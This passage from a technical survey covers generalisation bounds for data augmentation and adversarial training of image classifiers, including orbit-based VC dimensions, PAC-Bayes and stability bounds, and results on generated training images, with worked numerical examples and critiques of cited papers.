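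Transformation families with few parameters are easier to cover. For example, rotations of 0 to 60 degrees can be divided into 60 one-degree intervals. With 10,000 images and 970 random rotations of each, every image has a copy in every interval with probability at least 95%. In that case, if the loss changes by at most $L$ per degree, the worst-case training risk is at most $L$ above the average, over images, of the highest loss among each image's copies. Thirty evenly spaced rotations per image would give the same guarantee. A low average loss over the copies is not enough, because the bound uses the highest loss for each image.

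Both arguments bound only the worst-case training risk. Bounding the risk on new images also requires a bound on the complexity of the worst-case loss class, as in the proofs of the previous two sections.

### Orbits and ordinary error

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, ask how many original examples a learner needs for low error on unaltered data if it trains on every transformed copy of each example. Their transformations form a group, so the inputs fall into separate orbits, each consisting of all the transformed versions of one input. The true label is the same throughout the orbit of any input that can occur.

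The answer depends on what the best classifier in the class can do. For example, suppose the possible inputs are $\pm1$ and $\pm2$, the transformation flips the sign, and the natural data are 1 and 2, both with label 0. The next paragraphs define two dimensions, $v_{\text{o}}$ and $v_{\text{ao}}$.

| Setting | What some classifier in the class labels correctly | Example of a class with one classifier | Sample size that suffices, up to logarithms |
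|---|---|---|---|
| Invariantly realisable | Natural data and all their copies | Always outputs 0 | $v_{\text{o}}/\varepsilon$ |
| Relaxed realisable | All natural data, but perhaps not their copies | Outputs 1 on negative numbers only | $v_{\text{ao}}/\varepsilon$ |
| Agnostic | Perhaps not even all natural data | Outputs 1 on positive numbers only | $v_{\text{ao}}/\varepsilon^2$ |

The VC dimension across orbits, $v_{\text{ao}}$, is the size of the largest set of inputs from different orbits that the class shatters. The VC dimension of orbits, $v_{\text{o}}$, is defined the same way but counts only classifiers that give a single label to the whole orbit of each input in the set. Therefore $v_{\text{o}}\le v_{\text{ao}}\le v$, where $v$ is the ordinary VC dimension.

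Rotating ten images by multiples of 90 degrees gives 40 versions in ten orbits. If a class can label the 40 versions in every possible way, then $v=40$ and $v_{\text{ao}}=v_{\text{o}}=10$. If we keep only the classifiers that always give an upright image and its upside-down version different labels, $v$ falls to 30 and $v_{\text{ao}}$ remains 10, but $v_{\text{o}}$ falls to 0 because no remaining classifier gives a whole orbit the same label.

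Augmentation helps in the invariantly realisable setting, where it needs a sample of order $v_{\text{ao}}/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms. For every class there is a group with $v_{\text{ao}}\le5$ for which any learner that does not know the transformations needs a sample of order $v/\varepsilon$. Suppose 100 images fall into two orbits and the class can label them in every way. A learner that knows the orbits can infer all 100 labels from one labelled image in each orbit, whereas a learner that does not know them has to guess the label of every image it has not seen.

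Augmentation is still not optimal, because it uses the orbits of the training examples but not the orbit of the new input. Let the inputs be the nonzero integers from $-200$ to 200, and let the transformation flip the sign. Each classifier outputs 1 on exactly 100 of the positive numbers and 0 elsewhere. The population consists of the 100 positive numbers on which a randomly chosen classifier outputs 0. After seeing 50 of them, a proper learner must output 1 on 100 of the 150 unseen positive numbers. On average a third of its choices belong to the population, so its error is about 33%. Training on the negative copies does not help, since every classifier already labels them correctly.

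The optimal learner of Shao and colleagues considers only classifiers that are constant on the orbits of the training examples and of the new input. In the example, every classifier outputs 0 on $-i$, so any classifier that is constant on the orbit of $i$ must also output 0 on $i$. The learner therefore makes no errors, even without training data. However, it is improper and must repeat this calculation for every new input.

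In the relaxed realisable setting, augmentation can do harm. Suppose a dataset shows land birds on land and water birds on water, and the transformation swaps the backgrounds. The class has two classifiers that look only at the background. One associates water with water birds, and the other does the opposite. A single original photograph is enough to pick the right one. On the augmented data, however, each classifier is right on one version of every photograph and wrong on the other, so their training errors are equal. Any learner that cannot tell originals from copies needs a number of examples proportional to the number of different photographs. The optimal learners in this setting and in the agnostic setting keep track of which examples are original.

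The harm in this example is only to ordinary risk. Under an adversary who may swap the background, both classifiers have a per-example worst-case risk of 1, so neither is robust, and their tie on the augmented data correctly reflects this.

A measurement of invariance would connect the two risks. Let $\eta(\theta)$ be the probability that some transformation changes the model's answer on a new image. An adversary succeeds only if the model already errs on the unaltered image or the transformation changes its answer, so

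$$r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\le r(\theta)+\eta(\theta).$$

Estimating $\eta$ requires fresh images but no labels. Suppose the ordinary risk is at most 5%, and that for 1% of 10,000 fresh images, at least one transformation changes the classifier's prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, $\eta$ is at most 2.2% with 95% confidence, so the per-example worst-case risk is at most 7.2%. The estimate requires searching all transformations of each image, which is easy for four rotations but impractical for small changes to every pixel.

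Most of the theory also excludes small perturbations because it assumes that the transformations form a group. Small perturbations do not, since two changes of the maximum size can add up to a larger one. Rotations of up to 60 degrees have the same problem. The optimal learner for the invariantly realisable setting does not need the transformations to form a group, but Shao and colleagues leave open how to state guarantees for augmentation under arbitrary transformations.

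### Variance reduction by averaging

In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) first simplify the analysis with a stronger assumption, that transformed data have exactly the same distribution as the originals. For example, upside-down photographs would have to be as common as upright ones. Under this assumption, the averaged augmented risk equals the ordinary risk.

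Let $g(x,y)$ be a fixed model's loss and $\bar g(x,y)$ its average over the orbit of $x$. The variance of the loss splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(g)=\operatorname{Var}(\bar g)+\mathbb E\big[\text{variance of }g\text{ within the orbit}\big].$$

Averaging over all copies removes the last term, as *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) also explains. This makes the training average a more precise estimate of the risk, although the number of independent images stays the same.

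Suppose a classifier errs at exactly one of four rotations for 40% of images and never errs on the rest. Its ordinary risk is 0.1, and the variance of its loss is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. Averaging the loss over the four rotations gives 0.25 on 40% of images and 0 on the others. The variance falls to 0.015, so averaging improves precision as much as collecting six times as many images would. If the classifier instead errs at all four rotations of 10% of images and never on the rest, the ordinary risk is the same but averaging does not reduce the variance.

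The per-example worst-case risk is 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Averaging reduces variance most when the loss depends strongly on the transformation, but the average is then a poor estimate of the worst case.

Averaging also lowers the Rademacher complexity of the loss class or leaves it unchanged. The maximum over hypotheses of an average over transformations is at most the average of the maxima. Since transformed data have the same distribution as the originals, each of these maxima has the same expected value as without augmentation. This argument fails for the worst-case loss class, which uses the maximum over transformations instead of the average.

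When the original and transformed distributions are only approximately equal, augmentation introduces bias. For a loss that is $L$-Lipschitz in the input, the averaged augmented risk differs from the ordinary risk by at most $L$ times the average Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Chen and colleagues conclude that augmentation may then help or harm, depending on whether the lower variance outweighs the bias. They distinguish their theory from work on random or adversarial noise because adding noise cannot leave the data distribution exactly unchanged.

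### Three terms for the generalisation gap

The information-theoretic bound of Bouyahia and colleagues has a separate term for this mismatch. Let $P_{\mathcal A}$ be the distribution of randomly transformed examples, $S$ the $n$ original training examples, $E$ the $k$ random transformations applied to each, and $W$ the trained model. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected difference between the ordinary risk and the average loss on the training copies is, in absolute value, at most

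$$\frac12\left(\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_{\mathcal A})}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(S;W)}{n}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\sqrt{\frac{2\,I_i(E;W)}{k}}\right).$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the mutual information $I(S;W)$ measures, in nats, how much information the trained model contains about the training set. In the last term, $I_i(E;W)$ is the information that the model contains about the random transformations, given example $i$. The proof splits the gap into three differences: ordinary risk minus averaged augmented risk, averaged augmented risk minus its exact average on the training examples, and that exact average minus the average over the sampled copies.

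If the model contains 1,000 nats of information about 50,000 training images, the middle term is 0.1. The last term is zero if training uses every transformation in a finite group, because the transformations are then not chosen at random.

The first term does not shrink with more data. Suppose augmentation leaves half the images upright and rotates the others to positions that never occur naturally. The divergence is then $\log2$, and the first term contributes 0.59. If augmentation rotates every image to such positions, the divergence is infinite. A developer who cares about the averaged augmented risk can drop the first term. The middle term can also be infinite, for example when training is deterministic and the parameters vary continuously with the data. A second version of the bound, which measures the information about each example separately, is tighter.

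In *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, Zheng and Teng (2026) raise the same concern for training data from several sources, arguing that augmentation increases uncertainty and makes generalisation less stable. For a single source, their bound on the gap between the training risk on augmented data and the ordinary risk contains the term $\sigma\,\mathbb E\|x'-x\|$, where $\sigma$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and $x'$ is the altered version of $x$. This term loosens the bound however many examples there are, but a looser bound does not imply a higher risk.

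For several sources, or domains, such as photographs and sketches, they prove that applying the same random transformation to all of them brings their distributions closer together. Let $K$ be the Jensen–Shannon divergence among $m$ domains, which measures how easily one can tell them apart. By Fano's inequality, the average probability of misidentifying the domain is at least

$$1-\frac{K+\log2}{\log m}.$$

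With 16 domains, reducing $K$ from 1.0 to 0.5 raises this lower bound from 0.39 to 0.57. Zheng and Teng apply a version of the inequality to the distance between a classifier and the best classifier for each domain. They infer that augmentation increases this distance and therefore loosens an upper bound on the risk in new domains.

That inference compares only lower bounds. The true probability could fall from 0.8 to 0.6 while its lower bound rises from 0.39 to 0.57, so the theorem does not show whether augmentation increases the distance. The paper has no experiments and includes a note that the proofs may contain minor errors. Its bounds concern ordinary risk, so even if this step were sound, they would not show whether augmentation improves robustness to attacks.

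### Generated images in adversarial training

A generative model can produce images that are not altered copies of any one training image. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) use such images for adversarial training. They train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the original dataset and use the classifier to label the generated images. They then adversarially train a second classifier on both the original and generated images.

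They give three conditions under which training on generated images alone would produce a classifier as robust as training on the true distribution:

- The labelling classifier is correct on every realistic image.
- The generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies within the attack range of a realistic one and receives a different label.
- The generator has a positive probability of producing images in every region of realistic images.

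The result assumes unlimited generated data and a model that can represent any function. For a model of limited capacity, Gowal and colleagues replace the last two conditions with the much stronger condition that the generated and true distributions are equal.

The second condition needs to cover twice the attack range. Suppose all real images are at 0 on a number line and have label A. A generator places 10% of its images there and 90% at $1.5\varepsilon$, which the labelling classifier labels B. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ cannot move an image from 0 to $1.5\varepsilon$, so all three conditions hold. But it can move images from either place to $0.75\varepsilon$, so no classifier is robust at both. Minimising the adversarial risk on the generated data protects the more common images at $1.5\varepsilon$ and leaves every real image open to attack. This conflict cannot arise if all generated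 images within $2\varepsilon$ of a real image share its label.

These conditions directly concern the per-example worst-case risk, but they are not a generalisation bound. They do not specify how many images are enough or estimate the error when a condition holds only approximately.

Experiments from 2021 suggest that generated images can help even when the conditions don't hold. Gowal and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a million generated images from each source, and attacked it with changes of at most 8/255 per colour value. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) in the table compares generated and real images in the feature space of another network, and lower values mean a closer match.

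| Source of generated images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
| Gaussian distribution fitted to each class | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN, a generative adversarial network | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.2 | 60.7% |

Even the very blurry Gaussian images helped slightly when they made up 20% of each training batch. DDPM images gave a more robust classifier than StyleGAN2 images, although StyleGAN2 had the better FID, so realism was not the only factor. With DDPM images, a labelling classifier with an accuracy of only 74.5% still led to a robust accuracy of 58.2%.

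Gowal and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to new images that complement the training set. They found each new image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other new images. For Mixup's blended images, the neighbour was a training image 90% of the time and a test image 4%. For images generated by DDPM, both figures were 29%. The section on measured error gives current results with generated images.

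### A bound that counts generated images

Images from a fixed generator can be independent of one another, unlike augmented copies of the same photograph. But the generator depends on the training set, and its distribution $G$ usually differs from the true distribution $P$. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (Zheng, Wu and Li, 2023) handles both problems with algorithmic stability. A training algorithm is $\beta$-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most $\beta$.

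Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, extend their theorem to the excess risk, which is the trained model's risk minus the lowest risk in its class. Suppose training uses $n$ real images and $\alpha n$ generated ones. For losses between 0 and 1, the excess risk is with high probability at most, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d_{\text{TV}}(P,G)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)n}}+B_\beta+\frac{\mathcal T\log n}{1+\alpha}\log\frac1\delta+\hat r_{\text{mix}}(\theta).$$

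The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $G$ give to the same event. $B_\beta$ contains the terms proportional to $\beta$, and $\hat r_{\text{mix}}$ is the training risk on real and generated images together. The quantity $\mathcal T$ measures how much the distribution of the generated sample can change when one real training image changes.

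With 50,000 real images and $\delta=0.05$, adding 50,000 generated ones increases the sample size in the square-root term, but reduces that term only from 0.0077 to 0.0055. Ignoring constants and the other terms, the bound improves only if the total variation distance is below 0.0023. The stability terms are a bigger obstacle. One of them is about $194\beta$ here, so it exceeds 1 unless $\beta$ is below about 0.005. Under zero-one loss, replacing one example can change a prediction, and the only general guarantee is $\beta\le1$. Kua and Song therefore use the bound to interpret trends rather than to calculate a numerical guarantee.

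Kua and Song's experiments cover six image datasets, four generators and four classifier architectures. They trained every generator only on the classifier's own training set, so the generated images could not contain information from outside data. They added between 0.2 and 8 generated images per real image, and used between 20% and 100% of the real training data. For comparison, they added the same number of conventionally transformed images. All results are averages over three training runs.

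The total variation distance between the real and generated image distributions is too hard to compute, but any classifier gives a lower bound on it. If a classifier errs on 5% of real test images and 12% of generated ones, the distance is at least 0.07, apart from sampling error. Kua and Song took the largest such difference over their classifiers, using about 5,000 fresh images from each generator. Generators with a larger value tended to help less on five of the six datasets. The exception was Fashion-MNIST, where the values were too similar to separate the generators. On CIFAR-10, the variational autoencoder had the worst FID (113.9, compared with at most 11.0 for the others) and improved accuracy less.

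The room for improvement also mattered, because adding data cannot reduce the risk by more than the excess risk of the classifier trained on real images alone. On both CIFAR datasets, ResNet-18 was the most accurate architecture without generated images and gained the least from them. On DermaMNIST, a set of 6,306 training images of skin lesions, the order was reversed for two generators. Conventional augmentation achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps and without training a generator.

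These experiments measured accuracy on unaltered images, and the bound as stated concerns ordinary risk, but it can be extended to an adversary. Uniform stability limits the change in loss at every input, including altered ones, so the maximum loss over a transformation family also changes by at most $\beta$. The total variation term stays the same because the worst-case loss still lies between 0 and 1. Replacing $\hat r_{\text{mix}}$ with the worst-case training risk on the real and generated images then gives a bound on the per-example worst-case risk. To make this bound useful, a developer would have to run adversarial training on the mixture and show that the training algorithm is stable enough for $B_\beta$ to be small.

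## Proofs that depend on the training algorithm or on a distribution over models

A bound that holds for every model in a class has to allow for the worst one, even if training would never choose it. In the one-rotation example from the section on the consistency penalty, the class contains a memorising classifier for every possible training set, so any such bound is vacuous. If we add a classifier that is right on every image at both angles, and the training algorithm always returns it, the robust generalisation gap is 0 but the bound is still vacuous.

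Two kinds of proof depend on what training produces. PAC-Bayes proofs bound the average risk of a distribution over models, with a penalty for how far training moves that distribution. Stability proofs use the trained model's sensitivity to each training example.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The prior $\Pi$ is a probability distribution over models that the developer fixes before seeing the training data. The posterior $Q$ is a distribution that the developer may choose afterwards, for instance by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights. The penalty in the bound depends on their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

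$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\Pi)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{Q(\theta)}{\Pi(\theta)}\right].$$

With a uniform prior over 1,000 models, a posterior that puts all its weight on one model has a divergence of $\log1000\approx6.9$, the same logarithm as in the finite-class bound. A posterior spread evenly over 100 of the models has a divergence of $\log10\approx2.3$, so the bound improves if many models fit the data well.

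For a fixed model, the worst-case loss depends on one example at a time, so the standard PAC-Bayes theorem applies to it unchanged. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}[r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)]\le\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}[\hat r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\Pi)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The left side is the worst-case risk of a stochastic network, which draws new weights from $Q$ for each prediction. The bound holds even if the attacker sees the drawn weights, because each model in the average is evaluated on its own worst transformation.

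If the prior and the posterior are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. Suppose training on 50,000 images moves the weights a distance of 30 from the prior's centre. With $\sigma=0.1$, the divergence is 45,000 and the square root is about 0.67. With $\sigma=0.3$, the divergence falls to 5,000 and the square root to about 0.22, but the network must classify attacked training images correctly despite the larger noise in its weights. The bound is therefore useful only if the network tolerates such noise or the prior is centred close to the trained weights.

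Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, credit Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues with a non-vacuous 2023 PAC-Bayes bound for stochastic networks under adversarial corruption. Stochastic networks are easier to bound because the theorem above covers them directly. A guarantee for a single network without noise requires a further step, which can make the bound very large.

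### Votes and sampled perturbations

*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) studies majority votes for two-label problems, in which the posterior gives the voting weights. The vote's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of its members, the same factor of 2 as for the vote of Ahmadi and colleagues.

The averaged and averaged-max adversarial risks replace the exact search for the worst perturbation with random sampling. Each example has its own distribution of perturbations, which an attack procedure may supply. The averaged risk is the probability that the models' vote misclassifies an example under one perturbation drawn from this distribution. The averaged-max risk is the probability that the vote misclassifies it under at least one of $k$ sampled perturbations. The averaged-max risk is at least as high as the averaged risk and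 rises with $k$, but neither exceeds the per-example worst-case risk.

Viallard and colleagues also prove that the worst-case risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the randomly perturbed examples and the pseudo-distribution. The inequality is vacuous when this distance is 1, which can easily happen, for instance if the population contains finitely many images and the random perturbations have a continuous distribution.

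Let $\hat R$ be the average error of the vote's members on the perturbed training examples, and $R$ the same quantity for new data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\|R)\le\frac1n\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\Pi)+\log\frac{n+1}{\delta}\right],$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. As before, $n$ counts only original examples. This form is much tighter than a square-root bound when the training error is close to 0. With 5,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and both $\hat R$ and the divergence equal to 0, it gives $R\le0.0023$, while the square-root version gives 0.034.

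The theorem for the averaged-max risk uses the worst sampled perturbation for each member of the vote. A looser version, which is easier to minimise during training, uses the worst perturbation for the vote as a whole and adds a total variation term, which grows when different perturbations cause errors in different members.

Viallard and colleagues computed these bounds for votes among decision trees that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. They used about 7,000 images to train the trees and the prior, then 5,000 others to adjust the voting weights and calculate the bounds. The posterior therefore only reweights trees that already worked, which helps keep the divergence small. To perturb each example, they attacked the prior's vote with projected gradient descent (PGD), using changes of Euclidean length at most 1, and added small random noise in 100 different ways. The table gives results for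 trees whose outputs are rounded to $+1$ or $-1$.

| Training | Averaged risk on test data | Bound | Averaged-max risk on test data | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.3% | 57.7% | 32.5% | 68.4% |
| Uniform random noise | 15.1% | 35.5% | 19.0% | 45.4% |
| Noisy PGD attacks | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 13.7% |

All of these bounds are non-vacuous. But with unrounded outputs, the looser version exceeded 1 in every test with an attack, because the worst perturbation differed between trees.

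The guarantees apply to perturbations sampled around an attack on the prior's vote, so they do not limit what an attacker could do after studying the final vote. Under ordinary PGD, the votes trained on noisy PGD attacks misclassified 2.8% of test images, more than either sampled risk in the last row. The factor-of-two argument does extend to the true worst case, where the vote's per-example worst-case risk is at most twice the average worst-case risk of its members. But using the stochastic bound this way requires computing each tree's exact worst-case training risk, or an upper bound on it.

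### From noisy weights to a single network

Xiao, Sun and Luo derive a bound for a single noise-free network. They choose Gaussian noise small enough that, with probability at least 1/2, it changes the worst-case margin by at most $\gamma/2$ at every input. When it does, the noisy network's worst-case margin is at most $\gamma/2$ wherever the original network errs under attack, so the stochastic bound also limits the original network's risk.

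An earlier proof by Farnia, Zhang and Tse compared the outputs of two networks, each on its own attacked input. The proof required the gradient of the loss with respect to the input never to come close to 0. Xiao, Sun and Luo avoid this assumption by comparing the lowest margin an attack can produce on each network. By the inequality behind the sup-norm covers, these two margins differ by at most the largest difference between the networks' margins at any point in the neighbourhood.

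For a ReLU network with $l$ layers of at most $h$ units and weight matrices $W_i$, inputs of length at most $\rho$ and attacks of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$r_{\text{ex}}\le\hat r_{\text{ex},\gamma}+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(\rho+\varepsilon)^2\,l^2h\log(lh)\,\Phi+\log(ln/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}}\right),$$

$$\Phi=\prod_{i=1}^l\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^l\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

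Here $\hat r_{\text{ex},\gamma}$ is the share of training examples whose margin an attack can reduce to $\gamma$ or less. Without an attack, the formula becomes Neyshabur and colleagues' 2017 bound. For images of length 10 and attacks of length 1, the adversary increases the main part of the complexity term by 10%. For other transformation families, $\rho+\varepsilon$ is replaced by the largest length of any transformed image, so rotations that preserve length add nothing to this term.

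The computed values for VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, are far above 1. Each gap is the difference between training and test error.

| Dataset | Ordinary gap | Ordinary bound | Robust gap | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | $1.33\times10^4$ | 9.67% | $3.23\times10^4$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | $1.34\times10^9$ | 51.41% | $5.97\times10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | $3.41\times10^{11}$ | 78.82% | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

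Most of the excess comes from requiring the noise to be harmless at every possible input, which introduces the product of the spectral norms. If each of 19 layers has a spectral norm of 2, the squared product is about $2.7\times10^{11}$.

Adversarial training increases $\Phi$, and Xiao, Sun and Luo suggest that this increase, rather than any extra term for the attack, explains the larger robust gap. The bounds rank the three datasets in the right order, but the robust bounds exceed the measured gaps by factors of more than 300,000, so they cannot show how much of the difference is due to the weights. Viallard and colleagues classify the earlier bound of Farnia and colleagues as a uniform-convergence result despite its PAC-Bayes proof, and the same applies here because the final inequality holds for every network at once.

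In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) let the noise in different weights be correlated. If $R_i$ is the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $i$, their bound contains the extra term $-\sum_i\log\det R_i$ and replaces the width $h$ with the largest eigenvalues of related matrices for the rows and columns. To make the bound smaller, they add a penalty on correlations to adversarial training, estimating the correlations from each layer's activations.

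Both changes to the formula favour independent noise. The determinant of a correlation matrix reaches its maximum of 1 only when there are no correlations, which is also when the row and column eigenvalues are smallest. With independent noise, the bound reduces to the form that Xiao, Sun and Luo had proved. A developer can choose independent noise for any trained network, so the theorem does not show that reducing the estimated correlations improves the best available guarantee. The penalty may still help in practice, but establishing that requires experiments.

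Their second theorem also has an inconsistent assumption. It assumes that the noise is $u=qu_1+(1-q)u_2$, with one part for clean data and one for attacked data, and that the correlation matrix of $u$ is $qR_1+(1-q)R_2$. When $0<q<1$, both equations can hold only if $u_1=u_2$.

### Augmentation and flat minima

A network that tolerates noise in its weights lies in a flat minimum, a region of parameter space where the training loss stays low. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue that augmentation leads to such regions. They assume that the augmented copies of an image have positive probability density throughout a ball of radius $\gamma_{\mathcal A}$ around the original image.

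Their proof translates changes of the weights into changes of the input. If a small change of the weights alters the output on $x$, some change of $x$ usually has the same effect. A network with zero loss throughout the ball around each image therefore keeps zero loss when its weights move by up to

$$\gamma_\Theta=\gamma_{\mathcal A}\,\min_x\frac{\sigma_{\min}^x}{\sigma_{\max}^\theta},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}^x$ is the smallest singular value of the output's derivative with respect to the input, and $\sigma_{\max}^\theta$ is the largest with respect to the weights. The formula has an awkward consequence. A network that hardly responds to changes in the input has a small $\sigma_{\min}^x$, so the guaranteed flat region shrinks as augmentation makes the network more invariant.

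The proof then divides the parameter space into $M=\lceil\text{diameter}/\gamma_\Theta\rceil^p$ regions, where $p$ is the number of parameters. It bounds the risk on a new distribution by the training risk on augmented data, the total variation distance between the original and new distributions, and a complexity term that includes $\log(M)/n$ under a square root. Augmentation with greater coverage raises $\gamma_\Theta$ and so lowers $M$. But with 10 million parameters, 50,000 images and a diameter only twice $\gamma_\Theta$, the $\log(M)/n$ part still contributes about 11.8 after taking the square root.

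The distance term makes the bound hard to use against attacks, because it equals 1 if attacked images never occur in the original distribution. The density assumption also fails for rotations, because the rotated versions of an image form a curve in pixel space and do not fill a ball. Yoo and Yoon found that AugMix on CIFAR-100 produced many images close to the originals, while two methods that change an image's style or pass it through another network produced almost none. They report that methods whose images covered the area close to the originals tended to improve robustness more consistently. This association is more direct evidence than the theorem that small changes are useful.

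### How stability bounds the gap

Stability proofs for adversarial training apply $\beta$-uniform stability, which the bound for generated images also used, to the worst-case loss $\tilde g(\theta;z)$ of model $\theta$ on a labelled example $z$. If $\theta_S$ is the model trained on the set $S$, the condition is

$$\mathbb E\big[\tilde g(\theta_S;z)-\tilde g(\theta_{S'};z)\big]\le\beta$$

for every $z$ and all training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. The expectation runs over the algorithm's random choices.

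To see why this limits the gap, let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set after a fresh example $z'$ replaces $z_i$. Exchanging $z_i$ and $z'$ leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the expected loss of $\theta_S$ on $z_i$ equals that of $\theta_{S^{(i)}}$ on $z'$. Hence

$$\mathbb E\big[r_{\text{ex}}(\theta_S)-\hat r_{\text{ex}}(\theta_S)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\tilde g(\theta_S;z')-\tilde g(\theta_{S^{(i)}};z')\big]\le\beta.$$

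The bound does not depend on the richness of the model class, but it limits only the average generalisation gap over training sets and covers only models that the algorithm produces.

Hardt, Recht and Singer bounded $\beta$ in 2016 for stochastic gradient descent without an adversary. After each example, this algorithm moves the parameters against the gradient with step size $\alpha$. They assumed that the loss is convex and $L$-Lipschitz in the parameters and has a Lipschitz gradient, and they compared runs on two training sets that differ in one example. When both runs use the same example, a sufficiently small step does not move their parameters further apart. The runs use different examples in an average fraction $1/n$ of the steps, and each of these steps adds at most $2\alpha L$ to the distance. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2\alpha LT/n$, so $\beta\le2\alpha L^2T/n$.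 For $L=1$, $\alpha=0.01$ and one pass through the data ($T=n$), the bound is 0.02.

### What the maximum adds

Because the worst-case loss is a maximum over perturbations, its gradient can jump. For a linear model with a single weight $w$ and ordinary loss $-ywx$, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss to $-ywx+\varepsilon|w|$, which has a kink at $w=0$ because the worst perturbation changes direction there. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$, the step size is $\alpha=0.1$, and the two runs have reached $w=0.001$ and $w=-0.001$. A step on the same example moves the two weights past each other and increases the distance between them from 0.002 to 0.018.

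Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, limit the size of these jumps. The worst perturbed inputs for two models both lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. If the parameter gradient changes by at most $L_z$ per unit of input distance, the jump is at most $\eta=2L_z\varepsilon$. Each step on a shared example can then increase the distance between the runs by $\alpha\eta$. For convex losses, the expected robust generalisation gap is at most

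$$\alpha T\left(L\eta+\frac{2L^2}{n}\right).$$

The added term $\alpha TL\eta$ grows with the size of the attack and the length of training but does not shrink with more data. With the same numbers as before, $L_z=1$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, it exceeds 1 after about 1,600 steps and reaches 31 after one pass through 50,000 images.

In 2021, Xing, Song and Cheng used a general result for non-smooth convex losses. According to Xiao, Fan and colleagues, the resulting bound is of order $\alpha L^2\sqrt T+\alpha L^2T/n$. It does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so it cannot explain why stronger attacks lead to larger gaps, and it stays large even when the attack vanishes. Ignoring constants, however, it is the smaller of the two bounds once $T$ exceeds $(L/\eta)^2$, or about 250 steps in the example. After one pass it is about 2.2, which is still vacuous.

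Xiao, Fan and colleagues use their bound to explain robust overfitting. They add an optimisation error that falls with $\alpha T$, and find that the total is smallest after

$$T^*=\frac{\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta+2L^2/n}}$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta^*$ is the best parameter vector. If these are 1 apart, the example gives about 400 steps with the attack and 15,800 without it. Averaging the parameters over the course of training halves the bound on the gap. In experiments with a constant step size, robust test accuracy fell faster for larger attacks, as the theory suggests.

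Those experiments used neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The theorem for non-convex losses requires step sizes that shrink in proportion to $1/t$, and its bound again contains a term proportional to $\eta T$ that more data cannot remove. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that if the ordinary loss is smooth, the worst-case loss is still weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector makes it convex.

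### Bounds that use the data or several learners

Uniform stability considers the least favourable training sets. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, average over training sets instead. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the gradient between examples, and $r_0$ the difference between the worst-case risk at the start of training and the lowest possible one. For convex losses and a single pass, they bound the gap by

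$$\alpha TL\eta+\frac{2\alpha LT}{n}\Big((1+\sqrt2)\sigma+2\sqrt{\eta L}\Big)+\frac{4L\sqrt{\alpha r_0T}}{n}.$$

A good starting point lowers $r_0$, and similar gradients lower $\sigma$. But both appear only in terms divided by $n$. The first term, which dominated the earlier example, is the same as before.

Their non-convex theorem also uses the curvature of the loss at the starting point. They give a rate of $n^{-1/(1+c\kappa)}$, where $c$ sets the step size and $\kappa$ depends on the curvature. This rate follows from their formula only when there is no attack. With an attack ($\eta>0$) and $T=n$, the powers of $n$ cancel and the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

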